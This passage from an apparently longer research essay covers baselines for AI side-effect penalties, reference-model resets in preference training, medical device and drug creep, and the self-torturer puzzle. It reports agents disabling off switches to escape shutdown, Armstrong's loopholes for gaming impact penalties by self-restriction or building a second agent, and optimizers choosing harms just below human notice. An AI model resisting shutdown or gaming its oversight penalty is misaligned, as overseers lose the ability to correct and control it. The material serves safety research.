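In the sushi world, an agent without any penalty scored 0.8. Relative reachability and AUP scored 0 when measured from the starting state, and close to 1 with either of the other two baselines. Since both routes to the goal are equally long, even a small penalty is enough to make the agent take the dish. In the vase world, relative reachability with γ = 0.99 scored 0 from the never-acted baseline, because the agent put the vase back, while every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well. In the box world, the only distance measure that failed was the simple test of whether the agent can return, and it failed with all three baselines.

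Turner and colleagues tested agents in five worlds, including versions of the sushi, vase and box problems and one in which the agent can disable its off switch. An agent earned 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it did not observe the loss. With 30 random goals, the stepwise baseline and rollouts, AUP behaved as desired in all five. They then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent interfered with a moving pallet it should have left alone and disabled the off switch. With the never-acted baseline, it rescued the vase and put it back on the belt. When the penalty counted only losses of ability, the agent disabled the switch, because escaping shutdown is a gain in ability.

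The studies got different results on how a fixed baseline affects shutdown. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with the starting-state baseline left the off switch alone, perhaps because disabling it is irreversible. The effect thus seems to depend on details of the penalty and the simulation.

These results are from 2018 and 2019, and the researchers built each world to bring out a particular fault, so they show that the faults can occur but not how often they would occur elsewhere. The agents that used a baseline of inaction also had a perfect forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. More important for cumulative drift, the stepwise baseline did best in tests that were too short for the earlier changes it leaves out to add up. The vase episodes and all of Turner's lasted at most 20 steps.

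### Ways around the penalty

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued that the stepwise baseline is dynamically inconsistent. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if its present preferences conflict with those it will have later, so that it gains by restricting its own future choices. An outsider could exploit such an agent by selling it those restrictions.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward the first time it stands on a blue button eight steps away. It is also subject to AUP with one extra goal, standing on a red button seven steps away. Suppose the reward is 2 for blue, the value is 1 for red, and γ = 0.8, so that a reward n steps away is worth 0.8ⁿ of its full amount. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one. AUP penalizes the robot for moving closer to red and again for moving away, a total of 2 × (0.8³ − 0.8⁷) = 0.60.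 The blue button is worth only 2 × 0.8⁸ = 0.34 at the start, so the trip isn't worthwhile. A long detour away from the red button reduces the penalty to 0.42 but takes 46 steps, after which the reward is worth almost nothing.

Now suppose the robot can block itself from moving south for the next 40 turns, and that doing so does not in itself lower its score. The red button lies to the south, so the robot now needs 43 turns to reach it, wherever it walks in the meantime. The robot takes a single penalty for this loss of ability, 0.8⁷ − 0.8⁴³ = 0.21, and then goes straight to the blue button with no further penalty. Its net gain is 0.13. It had no use for the red button and would never have gone south to press it. It gave up the ability to move south only because the penalty depends on what it could have done.

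In a follow-up, Armstrong found that the trick works because AUP's penalty includes the best the agent could achieve with the actions open to it, and the agent can change which actions are open. Resetting the baseline is not the cause, since the same trick works with the starting-state and never-acted baselines, where the robot gains by making sure it can never get closer to the red button than seven steps. Relative reachability contains the same kind of calculation. A penalty on the state of the world alone would avoid the problem, though not entirely, since a designer can also describe "this robot can't go south" as a fact about the state. The argument is a good reason to be wary of penalties based on ability, but it does not favour a fixed baseline over a moving one.

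Armstrong also argued that an agent under the stepwise baseline could build a second agent and then do nothing. The penalty at every later step would be zero, whatever the second agent did, because the first agent's action and the baseline would both be doing nothing. With the never-acted baseline and a penalty on features of the world, the second agent's effects would count in full. Krakovna replied that a rollout would penalize the first agent for building the second, because the forecast would include the second agent's actions. Armstrong answered that the rollout in effect turns the stepwise baseline into a never-acted baseline that starts when the second agent does, and that some measures still leave loopholes. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this research, Naiff and Goel (2023) note that an agent could instead persuade a person to do the work.

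### Why the shape of the penalty matters

How much change a moving baseline allows also depends on how the penalty grows with distance. If an agent moves the world along a single line in 100 steps of 0.1, all in the same direction, the world ends up 10 from where it began.

| Charge for a distance x | 100 steps, each measured from the last state | End state, measured from the start |
|---|---|---|
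| x² | 1 | 100 |
| x | 10 | 10 |
| √x | 31.6 | 3.2 |
| Nothing up to a cap of 0.1 | 0 | Forbidden |

With a squared penalty, the moving baseline lowers the total by 99%, and the reduction grows as the steps shrink, as it did with the KL penalty on the fundraising letters. If the designers penalize the distance from the start after every step, and not just at the end, the squared penalties add up to about 3,384.

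If every unit of movement earns the same reward, a penalty on the squared distance from the start eventually stops the agent, while a penalty on the squared distance from the last state never does, as with the letters. A flat cap on the size of each step adds no penalty, no matter how long the series.

If the penalty is proportional to distance, splitting a move into small steps doesn't reduce the total. AUP's penalty is roughly of this kind, since it adds up absolute differences. But a proportional penalty doesn't provide a stopping point from either baseline, because if the reward for one unit of movement exceeds the penalty, the same is true of the next unit.

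Relative reachability penalizes further damage less as damage accumulates, even though its designers wanted a measure that was sensitive to the amount of damage. A world in which nothing can change except ten vases, each whole or broken, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Ignoring discounting, breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable and adds a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could make the later vases count for more.

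Designers can also apply a fixed-baseline penalty step by step. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent at each step for any increase in its distance from the baseline and credits it for any decrease. The intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent ends up. With the squared penalty and a starting-state baseline, the penalty is 0.01 for the first of the 100 steps and 1.99 for the last, and the total is 100. The weakness is that the agent receives no net penalty for damage it repairs before the end.

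### What each choice gives up

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. Measuring from the starting state assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent arrived. The never-acted baseline assumes that the processes already under way would have arranged it well without the agent. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to what the agent does. If the woman notices each month's change, judges it and corrects it, measuring from the last month is reasonable. If she doesn't, a moving baseline counts her failure to object as approval.

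A fixed baseline bounds the total change, but it becomes less useful with age. Five years after signing up, the woman may have moved, changed jobs and had a child. An assistant that measures from her first day would be penalized for every adjustment to her new life, including those she asked for. The never-acted baseline allows for changes she would have made anyway, but it requires predicting how her life would have gone without the assistant. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world tiny acts have large consequences, so the world with the agent soon differs from the world without it in countless details, such as the weather. A penalty that counts all of these would stop the agent from doing anything, and if the designers reduce the penalty until it acts, they may also allow serious harm.

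A penalty that measures change rather than harm also penalizes improvements. Lindner and his co-authors imagine an agent that finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its other work, and would be penalized for it. Undoing an old change can also be worse than leaving it, because, as Naiff and Goel warn, people may have made decisions that rely on it. An assistant that suddenly handed 150 decisions a week back to the woman would return to the baseline but make her life much harder.

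In a 2020 post under the name Vika, Krakovna proposed two repairs that keep the never-acted baseline and deal with offsetting separately. One is to reward the agent at every step in which its task remains done. If the agent is rewarded at every step for an intact vase, it no longer gains by putting the vase back on the belt, but it still gains by closing the front door, because an open door was never part of the task. The other repair is for tasks that are rewarded only once. Whenever the agent earns its reward, the designers restart the never-acted baseline from the current state. This removes the reason to undo finished work, but it also makes the baseline move. If taking over five decisions counts as a finished task, the assistant gets a new baseline every month.

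Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the first repair. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also lead it to ignore harm that follows from the work. Many tasks have no moment of completion, since the agent earns rewards bit by bit. And an agent that is rewarded for as long as its task stays done has a new reason to resist shutdown. They suggest mapping which effects follow causally from the goal, so that the agent leaves those alone and may undo the rest, but leave open how to do this for tasks without a clear goal state.

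Naiff and Goel see a short window as a possible compromise. The agent plans several steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period. It would then close the door after shopping but leave a five-year-old change in place. The penalty would miss harm that appears after the window ends, as well as a slow series of changes that spans many windows.

Every baseline of inaction also needs a definition of doing nothing. Lindner and his co-authors object that doing nothing is not always safe. For an agent driving a car on a highway, it probably means a crash. This especially affects the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that moment, but it also affects the never-acted baseline if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), co-written by Krakovna, answers that a baseline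 need not be safe or wise. It represents what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a reference point for measuring impact and a standard for judging performance.

This reply does not cover every case. Krakovna and colleagues had already described a car on a winding road, where the default at every moment is a crash. Since a crash would spill any coffee in the car, the agent can spill it without penalty. A bad default therefore hides real harm, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a recommendation. The suggested remedy, a default of following the road, works for cars, but every new task needs its own default.

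### The choice since then

Later work has mostly kept the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for the usual reasons: comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause, and the stepwise comparison penalizes each action only once. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm relative to a reference action, which the designers either fix in advance or take from a baseline policy.

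It is less clear whether such penalties work outside toy worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that they are still limited to simple environments such as grid worlds, because they need to observe the full state of the world. But Turner and others had already extended AUP to more complex simulations in 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's calculations of ability with scores from any set of overseers, including smaller AI models, and applies the method to language-model agents. Its system compares each proposed action with a cautious default and becomes stricter after bad outcomes, which keeps their long-run rate below a chosen target. But it sets the default anew in every state, so the target does not limit cumulative drift unless the designers count drift itself as a bad outcome.

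## What has happened where each step was compared only with the last?

The grid-world tests were too short to show what a moving baseline does over many steps. Longer records exist for AI models and medical products. Developers of language and image models have tried both fixed and moving baselines in training. Medical companies have for decades introduced some new products by showing that they are similar to, or not much worse than, earlier ones.

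### The reference model in preference training

A language model usually learns to follow instructions from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. In RLHF, developers turn these choices into a separate reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) leaves that step out. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, developers can turn the formula for the best penalised policy around, so that the policy itself implies a reward:

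r(x) = β × ln(p(x) / p₀(x)) + a constant

Here p is the policy in training and p₀ is the reference model's policy. An answer has a high implied reward if the policy gives it more probability than the reference does. Training adjusts the policy until the implied rewards predict the recorded choices. If people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the usual statistical model of choice puts A's reward 1 above B's. With β = 0.1, the policy's odds of giving A rather than B must then be e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the reference model's.

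According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the reference is normally a frozen copy of the model, taken after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. If developers replace it with the newly trained model and train again on the same choices, the odds have to rise by another factor of 22,000. This is the accumulation described earlier for repeated penalised steps.

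A frozen reference also limits how much the model can improve, since the penalty applies to good departures as well as bad ones. Developers can weaken the penalty by lowering β, but only within a narrow range. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two language models at several values of β and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 804 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own. One model scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 at β = 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only 12.4 at 0.005. The other did best at 0.02, fell below its original score at 0.01, and stopped producing usable text at 0.005.

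### Gains from updating the reference

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated the reference during training instead. In their hard update, the current model replaces the reference after a set number of training steps. In their soft update, the reference becomes a blend of the two models' weights after every step. They called the DPO version TR-DPO, after "trust region", the zone around the current point within which an optimizer may move.

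The main test started from the base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO scored 18.2 on AlpacaEval 2, while TR-DPO scored 27.7 with a hard update every 32 steps and 27.3 with a soft update in which the current model made up 80% of the blend. For IPO, another preference method, the two kinds of update raised the score from 14.4 to 28.1 and 29.5. The gains were smaller when training started from a version of Llama 3 that already followed instructions well (from 40.3 to about 43 for DPO). Results were also uneven on an older family of models. At 6.9 billion parameters, the soft version of TR-DPO lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won, both in dialogue and in summarising posts.

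Gorbatovski and colleagues think a frozen reference causes trouble late in training. The model often lowers the probability of the preferred answers along with that of the rejected ones, shifting it to text unlike anything in the data. By then the training signal has flattened out, so the shift is hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores the signal. Models trained with an updated reference ended up further from the starting model than ordinary DPO models did, but scored higher at equal distances. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that moving away from the starting model is not bad in itself, and that "if it leads to improved metrics, it is beneficial". That is sound advice as long as the metrics keep measuring what people care about. GPT-4 did the grading in these tests, and Gorbatovski and colleagues question whether such grading is suitable.

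In theory, developers could get the same result with a frozen reference by lowering β, because n rounds with a moving reference have the same best policy as one round with β/n. In practice, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that lowering β did not match their reference updates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resetting the reference with weakening the penalty during training, which has the same optimum, and found that resetting did better. The equivalence holds for the best possible policy, which a real training run may never reach.

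Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that a frozen reference can hinder optimization. They construct a problem in which the original model gives a best answer at least once in every six attempts, and apply standard reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the original model. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answers falls almost to zero. Since the model learns only from answers it produces, it then has few best answers to learn from, and reaching the optimum can take exponentially many steps. A strong penalty would prevent this collapse but would also hold the model far below the optimum. A penalty weak enough to allow the optimum starts to pull the model back only after the collapse.

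Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of model, that developers who use resets can keep the penalty strong in every round and still reach the highest possible reward after enough rounds. The strong penalty makes each round an easy problem. But the theorem takes the reward as given, and if the reward is a proxy that is accurate only in familiar cases, the theorem implies that resets can carry the model past the point where the proxy fails, however strong the penalty in each round.

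Developers already reset the reference model in long training runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that, as training goes on, the penalty comes to dominate the objective and the updates shrink. To counter this, it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. Other developers have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics with checkable answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the language model families GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

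Ackermann and colleagues also found that resets can keep the proxy more accurate. When they trained models to summarise posts, the reward model predicted preferences better if they reset the reference. They trace this to the shape of the reward. If true quality changes smoothly, a reward model that scores two almost identical summaries very differently must be wrong about at least one, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. Resets tend to lead training to flatter regions. But Ackermann and colleagues do not show that this prevents a model from settling in a region that is flat and wrong, as could happen if the reward model slightly overrated every increase in a letter's urgency.

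### Errors that pass to the next round

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of DPO, using each round's model as the reference for the next. They started with Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on conversations in which people had marked the more helpful answer. After each round, the model wrote new answers, and a separate reward model ranked them to make new pairs. To imitate mistaken judgments, Fu and Xue then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a fixed share of the pairs, chosen at random. Another AI model, GPT-4.1-nano, compared the results with the answers of the model before any DPO. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each round's model won.

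| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean data the model improved in every round, though by less each time. When 10% of the pairs were wrong, it improved for two rounds and then got worse. On questions from a different source, its score fell from 57.4 to 51.1 in the third round, losing nearly everything it had gained in the first two. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that the second model had absorbed and, as the new reference, passed on.

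The last two rows resemble the coin-flip version of the fundraising letters. When half the pairs are wrong, the labels carry no information about quality, and the model stays near 50. When 70% are wrong, each round makes the model worse. Random mistakes and a shared bias had different effects here, as expected from the arithmetic of steps. That arithmetic alone doesn't explain the drop at 10%, because nine labels in ten were still right. That drop comes from a single small model, so it is better evidence that errors can build up than of how often they do.

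To fix this, Fu and Xue make the next reference a weighted average of all the models so far. They choose the weights by how well the averaged model predicts people's preferences, with a term that discourages putting all the weight on one model. With 10% of the pairs wrong, the third round reached 68.4 instead of 59.7, while a plain average reached 63.7. Like mixing fixed data into every round, averaging ties each round partly to the past. But it doesn't guarantee the early models any particular share, and it doesn't limit how much more likely an output can become. With 70% of the pairs wrong, the score fell from 49.2 to 46.4 even with the weighted average.

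In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied the hard update from TR-DPO to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates pictures from text. They trained it on about 900,000 pairs of pictures that people had ranked. When they replaced the reference every 32 steps, the model lost its ability to produce plausible pictures. They attribute this to decay in the reference itself. Once the reference has decayed, penalizing the model for moving away from it no longer keeps the model close to a good one.

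Kang and colleagues let the reference move but limited its distance from the original model. They estimated the KL divergence between the two during training and stopped updating the reference once the divergence passed a small threshold. They then measured how often five automatic scorers preferred the trained model's pictures to the original's. The average was 69.4% for DPO with a frozen reference and 76.8% with the limited update. Also giving more weight to certain stages of image generation raised it to 78.8%. Cutting the penalty to a fifth barely helped (69.5%), as did resetting the reference to the original whenever the divergence passed the threshold (69.6%).

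Once the reference stops moving, the penalty has a fixed baseline again. In the letter example, suppose designers let the reference move until it is 3.125 nats from the start. It gets there after five rounds, with a mean urgency of 2.5. Every later round starts from that reference and ends at a mean urgency of 3, so twenty rounds give the same result as a thousand. The cap works only if it is set where the proxy can still be trusted. Kang and colleagues found their limit by trial, using scorers trained on people's ratings of ordinary pictures.

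### Do the values a model expresses drift too?

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models express. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families answered each of 550 questions, on 11 subjects such as immigration and abortion, five times at many points in training. GPT-4o classed the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it on 92.

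Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. On immigration, a small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training steps. When trained on an artificial set of instructions instead, the same model became 15 points more supportive. Preference training on two standard datasets then changed the mix of answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers take much the same position and differ mostly in length, tone and style.

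Bhatia and colleagues tested this explanation with a new dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer for and one against a position. DPO could now shift the model's opinions a long way. When the dataset favoured support for immigration, which the model already leaned towards, the share of supportive answers rose by 53 points. Another method, PPO, hardly moved the model, which is consistent with its explicit penalty for moving away from the supervised model. The model moved more when they weakened that penalty.

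Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift in ordinary preference training as minimal, but they report that supportive answers on climate change rose 27 points with one method and 20 points with another. PPO and DPO also had a fixed reference, and the study followed only one stretch of preference training. A small drift like this can still add up over repeated rounds if later data lean the same way.

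### Devices cleared by their likeness to older ones

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device can usually file a premarket notification, called a 510(k), instead of showing in clinical trials that the device is safe and effective. The filing has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, which the maker chooses. The two must have the same purpose, and any difference in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have cleared the predicate in the same way, by comparison with an earlier one. Such chains lead back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress brought medical devices under this system.

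*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL, a DePuy implant in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup, through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. The chain goes back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, a type that surgeons had largely given up in favour of metal on plastic. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial of the implant itself. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 people worldwide had received one. Registry figures from England and Wales showed that roughly one in eight patients with the XL version needed another operation within five years.

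Critics call this predicate creep. A device can differ only a little from each of its predicates but a great deal from devices further back in the chain, and those earlier devices may have been flawed. A device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can still serve as a predicate, because the law excludes only devices that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has ruled against.

Software allows larger steps. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) covers devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of those with an AI component were compared with an immediate predicate that had none. In radiology the task often changed along the chain, so a program that does one job could trace its clearance to a program that did another. The study found only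 a few recalls that might have involved the AI component. It therefore documents drift in what the devices are and do, but leaves open whether patients have been harmed.

The FDA has tried several remedies. In 2016 it required makers of metal-on-metal total hips to apply for full approval with evidence about the device itself, so those implants could no longer be cleared by comparison with an earlier product. For some well-understood kinds of device, a 2019 programme lets makers meet performance criteria published by the FDA instead of testing against a predicate, which replaces the last product with a fixed standard. Draft guidance from September 2023 advises makers to pick predicates that were cleared using well-established test methods, have performed as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This guards against inheriting a known fault, but it does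 not limit how far a chain can move from its first device, because each good new device can become the next predicate.

### Drugs that are not much worse than the last

Once a disease has an effective treatment, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical. Researchers may then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than the standard one by more than a set margin. A slightly weaker drug can be worth having if it is cheaper or easier to take. But if it becomes the standard for the next trial, the margin is then measured from the weaker drug.

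Suppose the first drug cures 80% of patients and each new drug is allowed to be up to 5 percentage points worse than the one before it. The second drug could then cure 75%, the third 70%, the fourth 65% and the fifth 60%, a quarter fewer patients than the first. If 60% of patients recover on a placebo, the fifth drug works no better than the placebo. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep.

A decline this fast is unlikely. A trial has to rule out a loss larger than the margin, so a drug that is exactly 5 points worse passes only about 2.5% of the time. Four such drugs in a row would all pass about once in 2.6 million attempts. Drugs with smaller losses pass more often. If each trial has about 1,350 patients per group, enough for an equally good drug to pass nine times in ten, a drug that is 2.5 points worse passes about 36% of the time. Eight steps of that size also lead to 60%, and they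 take about 22 trials if another drug of the same quality replaces each one that fails.

The calculation assumes that every new drug is worse than the last. Suppose instead that half the candidates are 2.5 points worse and half are 2.5 points better. The better ones nearly always pass, so the drugs that get through are on average about 1.2 points better than the one before, and the cure rate rises over time with the same margin. The outcome depends on the mix of candidates and on the trial measuring cures directly, which makes better drugs more likely to pass.

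In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated long series of trials. They varied how good the new drugs were, which drug served as the comparator, how the analysis handled uncertainty about the comparator's effect, and whether that effect changed between trials. Bio-creep was rare except when the comparator's effect changed. Non-inferiority trials assume that the standard drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials, an assumption called constancy. If bacteria become resistant, the first drug might cure 65% of patients instead of 80%, while 60% still recover on a placebo. A drug no better than the placebo is then only 5 points behind, and one that is barely better has a good chance of passing.

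One remedy is to compare every new drug with the original. A drug with a 60% cure rate would then be tested against one with 80%, and a 5-point margin would almost always exclude it. Another is to compare with the best drug available, so that the baseline can move up but not down. Either can become impractical, since doctors may no longer prescribe the original and resistance may have made it useless. The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority trials, issued in final form in 2016, ties the margin to how much better the standard drug is than a placebo. The margin may not exceed that advantage, and sponsors normally have to show that the new drug keeps a good part of it. This helps less if each new drug is compared only with the last. If every drug must keep half its predecessor's advantage, a lead of 20 points over placebo can shrink to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points in four generations.

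### Noticing the drift

With hip implants, drugs and repeated preference training, someone usually has a reason to use the full tolerance at each step. A manufacturer gains from choosing the predicate that is easiest to match, and a model gains reward from errors in its proxy. The steps can come much faster in training. The ASR XL's ancestry spans more than five decades, while Kang and colleagues' training run of 1,000 steps, with an update every 32, could replace its reference 31 times.

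Medicine also has outcomes on which people agree. Nobody doubted in 1976 or in 2010 that a cured infection is better than an uncured one, or that a second hip operation is bad. Drift along a chain can therefore be measured by comparing the latest product with the first, or by counting repeat operations in a registry. Registry data did reveal the problem with the ASR XL, but by then tens of thousands of people had received one.

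Some drift in AI models is just as easy to detect. Kang and colleagues could see that their pictures had become implausible, and Fu and Xue found the third-round decline by comparing each model with the one they had started from. Both comparisons rely on a standard that still applies after the drift, and the woman's friends have no such standard for judging her life with the assistant.

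## If people approve every step, can the result still be bad?

If people approve each step, they seem not to need a standard that still applies to the distant, unfamiliar life the steps could lead to. They only have to compare two neighbouring states, which look almost alike, and refuse any change that makes things worse.

Approving every step is enough to prevent a worse result if every approval reflects the same fixed ranking of states. Each approved step then leads to a higher-ranked state, so the last state must rank above the first, however many steps there are.

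### When approval works

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the best case for small steps with frequent correction. It describes the world as a list of attributes a person cares about. She wants more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. She can't write down the whole list, so she gives an AI system a proxy goal that counts only some of them.

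Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its true value is the sum of its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can sum to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The proxy counts only revenue and quality, and the system raises both by taking equally from the other two. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and quality reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits some attributes eventually lowers true value without limit, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

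The remedy is to let the person look at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. Each new proxy should count the attributes that currently add most to true worth for the resources they use. In the example, these are the scarcest ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close to the current state, any change that raises such a proxy also raises true worth. If the person always steps in before the system leaves that neighbourhood, true worth rises between interventions. On the path just described, she would switch the system off when all four attributes reached 5, the best possible state.

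The proof depends on several conditions. The system must be efficient, meaning it cuts an omitted attribute only where this serves the proxy. Otherwise it might destroy most of the diversity for a little revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The system must also move slowly compared with the checks. If the person did not check until revenue and quality had reached 7, she would find diversity and well-being at 1 and the total back at 16. And she must be able to tell, in every state, how much each attribute matters to her.

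Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to this last condition because someone who could measure every attribute and its contribution to true worth would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests a more modest procedure, in which people know only whether things are getting better or worse and stop the system when they get worse. This prevents a long decline but does not guarantee an improvement on the starting state, because the first stretch may do harm.

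Both procedures assume that there is a true worth that stays the same while the world changes, and that people can tell which way the world is moving. Without these assumptions, a series of approved steps can end almost anywhere.

### A thousand steps that nobody can feel

The philosopher Warren Quinn published the best-known example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears an electric device with 1,001 settings, from 0, where it is off, to 1,000, where the pain is excruciating. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. According to *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011), he may compare all the settings once a week, then returns to his present one and decides whether to move up by one. The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009) reports a version in which each move up pays $10,000. He can never turn the dial down.

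In Quinn's puzzle, the self-torturer gains $10,000 each week he moves up one pain setting. He feels no difference between one setting and the next, so moving up always looks like the right choice. At the last setting he has $10 million and would gladly return all of it to be free of the pain. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, which include eating one more bite, smoking one more cigarette and idling for one more moment.

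The psychologist Duncan Luce described the underlying structure in 1956. He imagined 401 cups of coffee, the first with one cube of sugar and the last with five, where each cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. A person who dislikes very sweet coffee prefers the first cup to the last, but can't tell any cup from its neighbour. Luce called this pattern a semiorder, in which a person prefers one option to another only if it is better by more than some threshold. If A is noticeably better than B, and B than C, then A is noticeably better than C. But A can also be noticeably better than C when the person can't tell A from B or B from C.

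Suppose the self-torturer notices a difference only between settings at least ten apart. The whole dial then spans a hundred times the smallest difference he can feel, but each move covers only a tenth of that difference. His weekly comparison shows him how bad the high settings are, so he doesn't lack information. He goes wrong because he decides each week by comparing only two neighbouring settings.

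An optimizer makes this worse. Suppose a system needs approval for every change and, among the changes people would approve, picks the one that raises its proxy most. Some of the best-scoring changes will do harm just too small for people to notice, since people would reject the same changes if the harm were a little larger. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the search favours undetected harm. People also tend to miss gradual changes, so more harm may go unnoticed when it builds up slowly than when it comes suddenly.

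### Must one of the steps be worse?

Some philosophers reply that a step can make the man worse off even if nobody can feel the difference. If the pain at setting 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one of the thousand steps must leave him worse off despite the payment. Suppose the pain at setting n is as bad for him as losing $20 × n².

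| Setting | Money received | Pain, valued in money | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| 250 | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| 500 | $5 million | $5 million | 0 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | $20 million | −$10 million |

The 251st step brings $10,000 and adds pain worth $10,020, a $20 loss that he can't feel. If he compares only neighbouring settings, he therefore goes on to 1,000. If he compares each new setting with the start, he stops at about 500, where the money only makes up for the pain. He does best by requiring each new setting to beat every earlier one, as in Demski's stopping rule for repeated quantilization, because he then stops near 250.

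Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to detect such small losses, a method that Tenenbaum and Raffman describe and criticise in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. The man tries the settings many times in random order and labels each experience as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. Since the first and last settings feel different, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often he uses each label. He might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he should treat this difference as evidence of more pain, and that at some point the extra money no longer makes up for the extra pain.

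If they are right, approving each step fails because people's judgments are too coarse, and better measurement would help. But to detect the difference between 3.7% and 4% nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, the man would need about 86,000 trials at each setting. If the rate rises by the same amount with every step, he would need only about 1,100 trials at each setting to compare settings ten steps apart. People who oversee an optimizer would therefore learn more by comparing states many steps apart than by examining each step more closely.

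Tenenbaum and Raffman object that at each setting the man may care only about how he feels now, and that the words he would use at other times don't change this. They also give a version of the puzzle in which no step is worse than any other. Suppose every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing a fatal mutation. The smoker then faces the same choice each time. According to the standard theory of rational choice, a person with stable preferences should either always smoke or never smoke. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems sensible.

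The result can still be bad if each update to an AI system carries a small, independent risk of irreversible harm. If that risk is one in 1,000 per update, the chance of at least one such harm over 1,000 updates is about 63%. An overseer who judges each update on its own and accepts the first has no new reason to refuse any later one.

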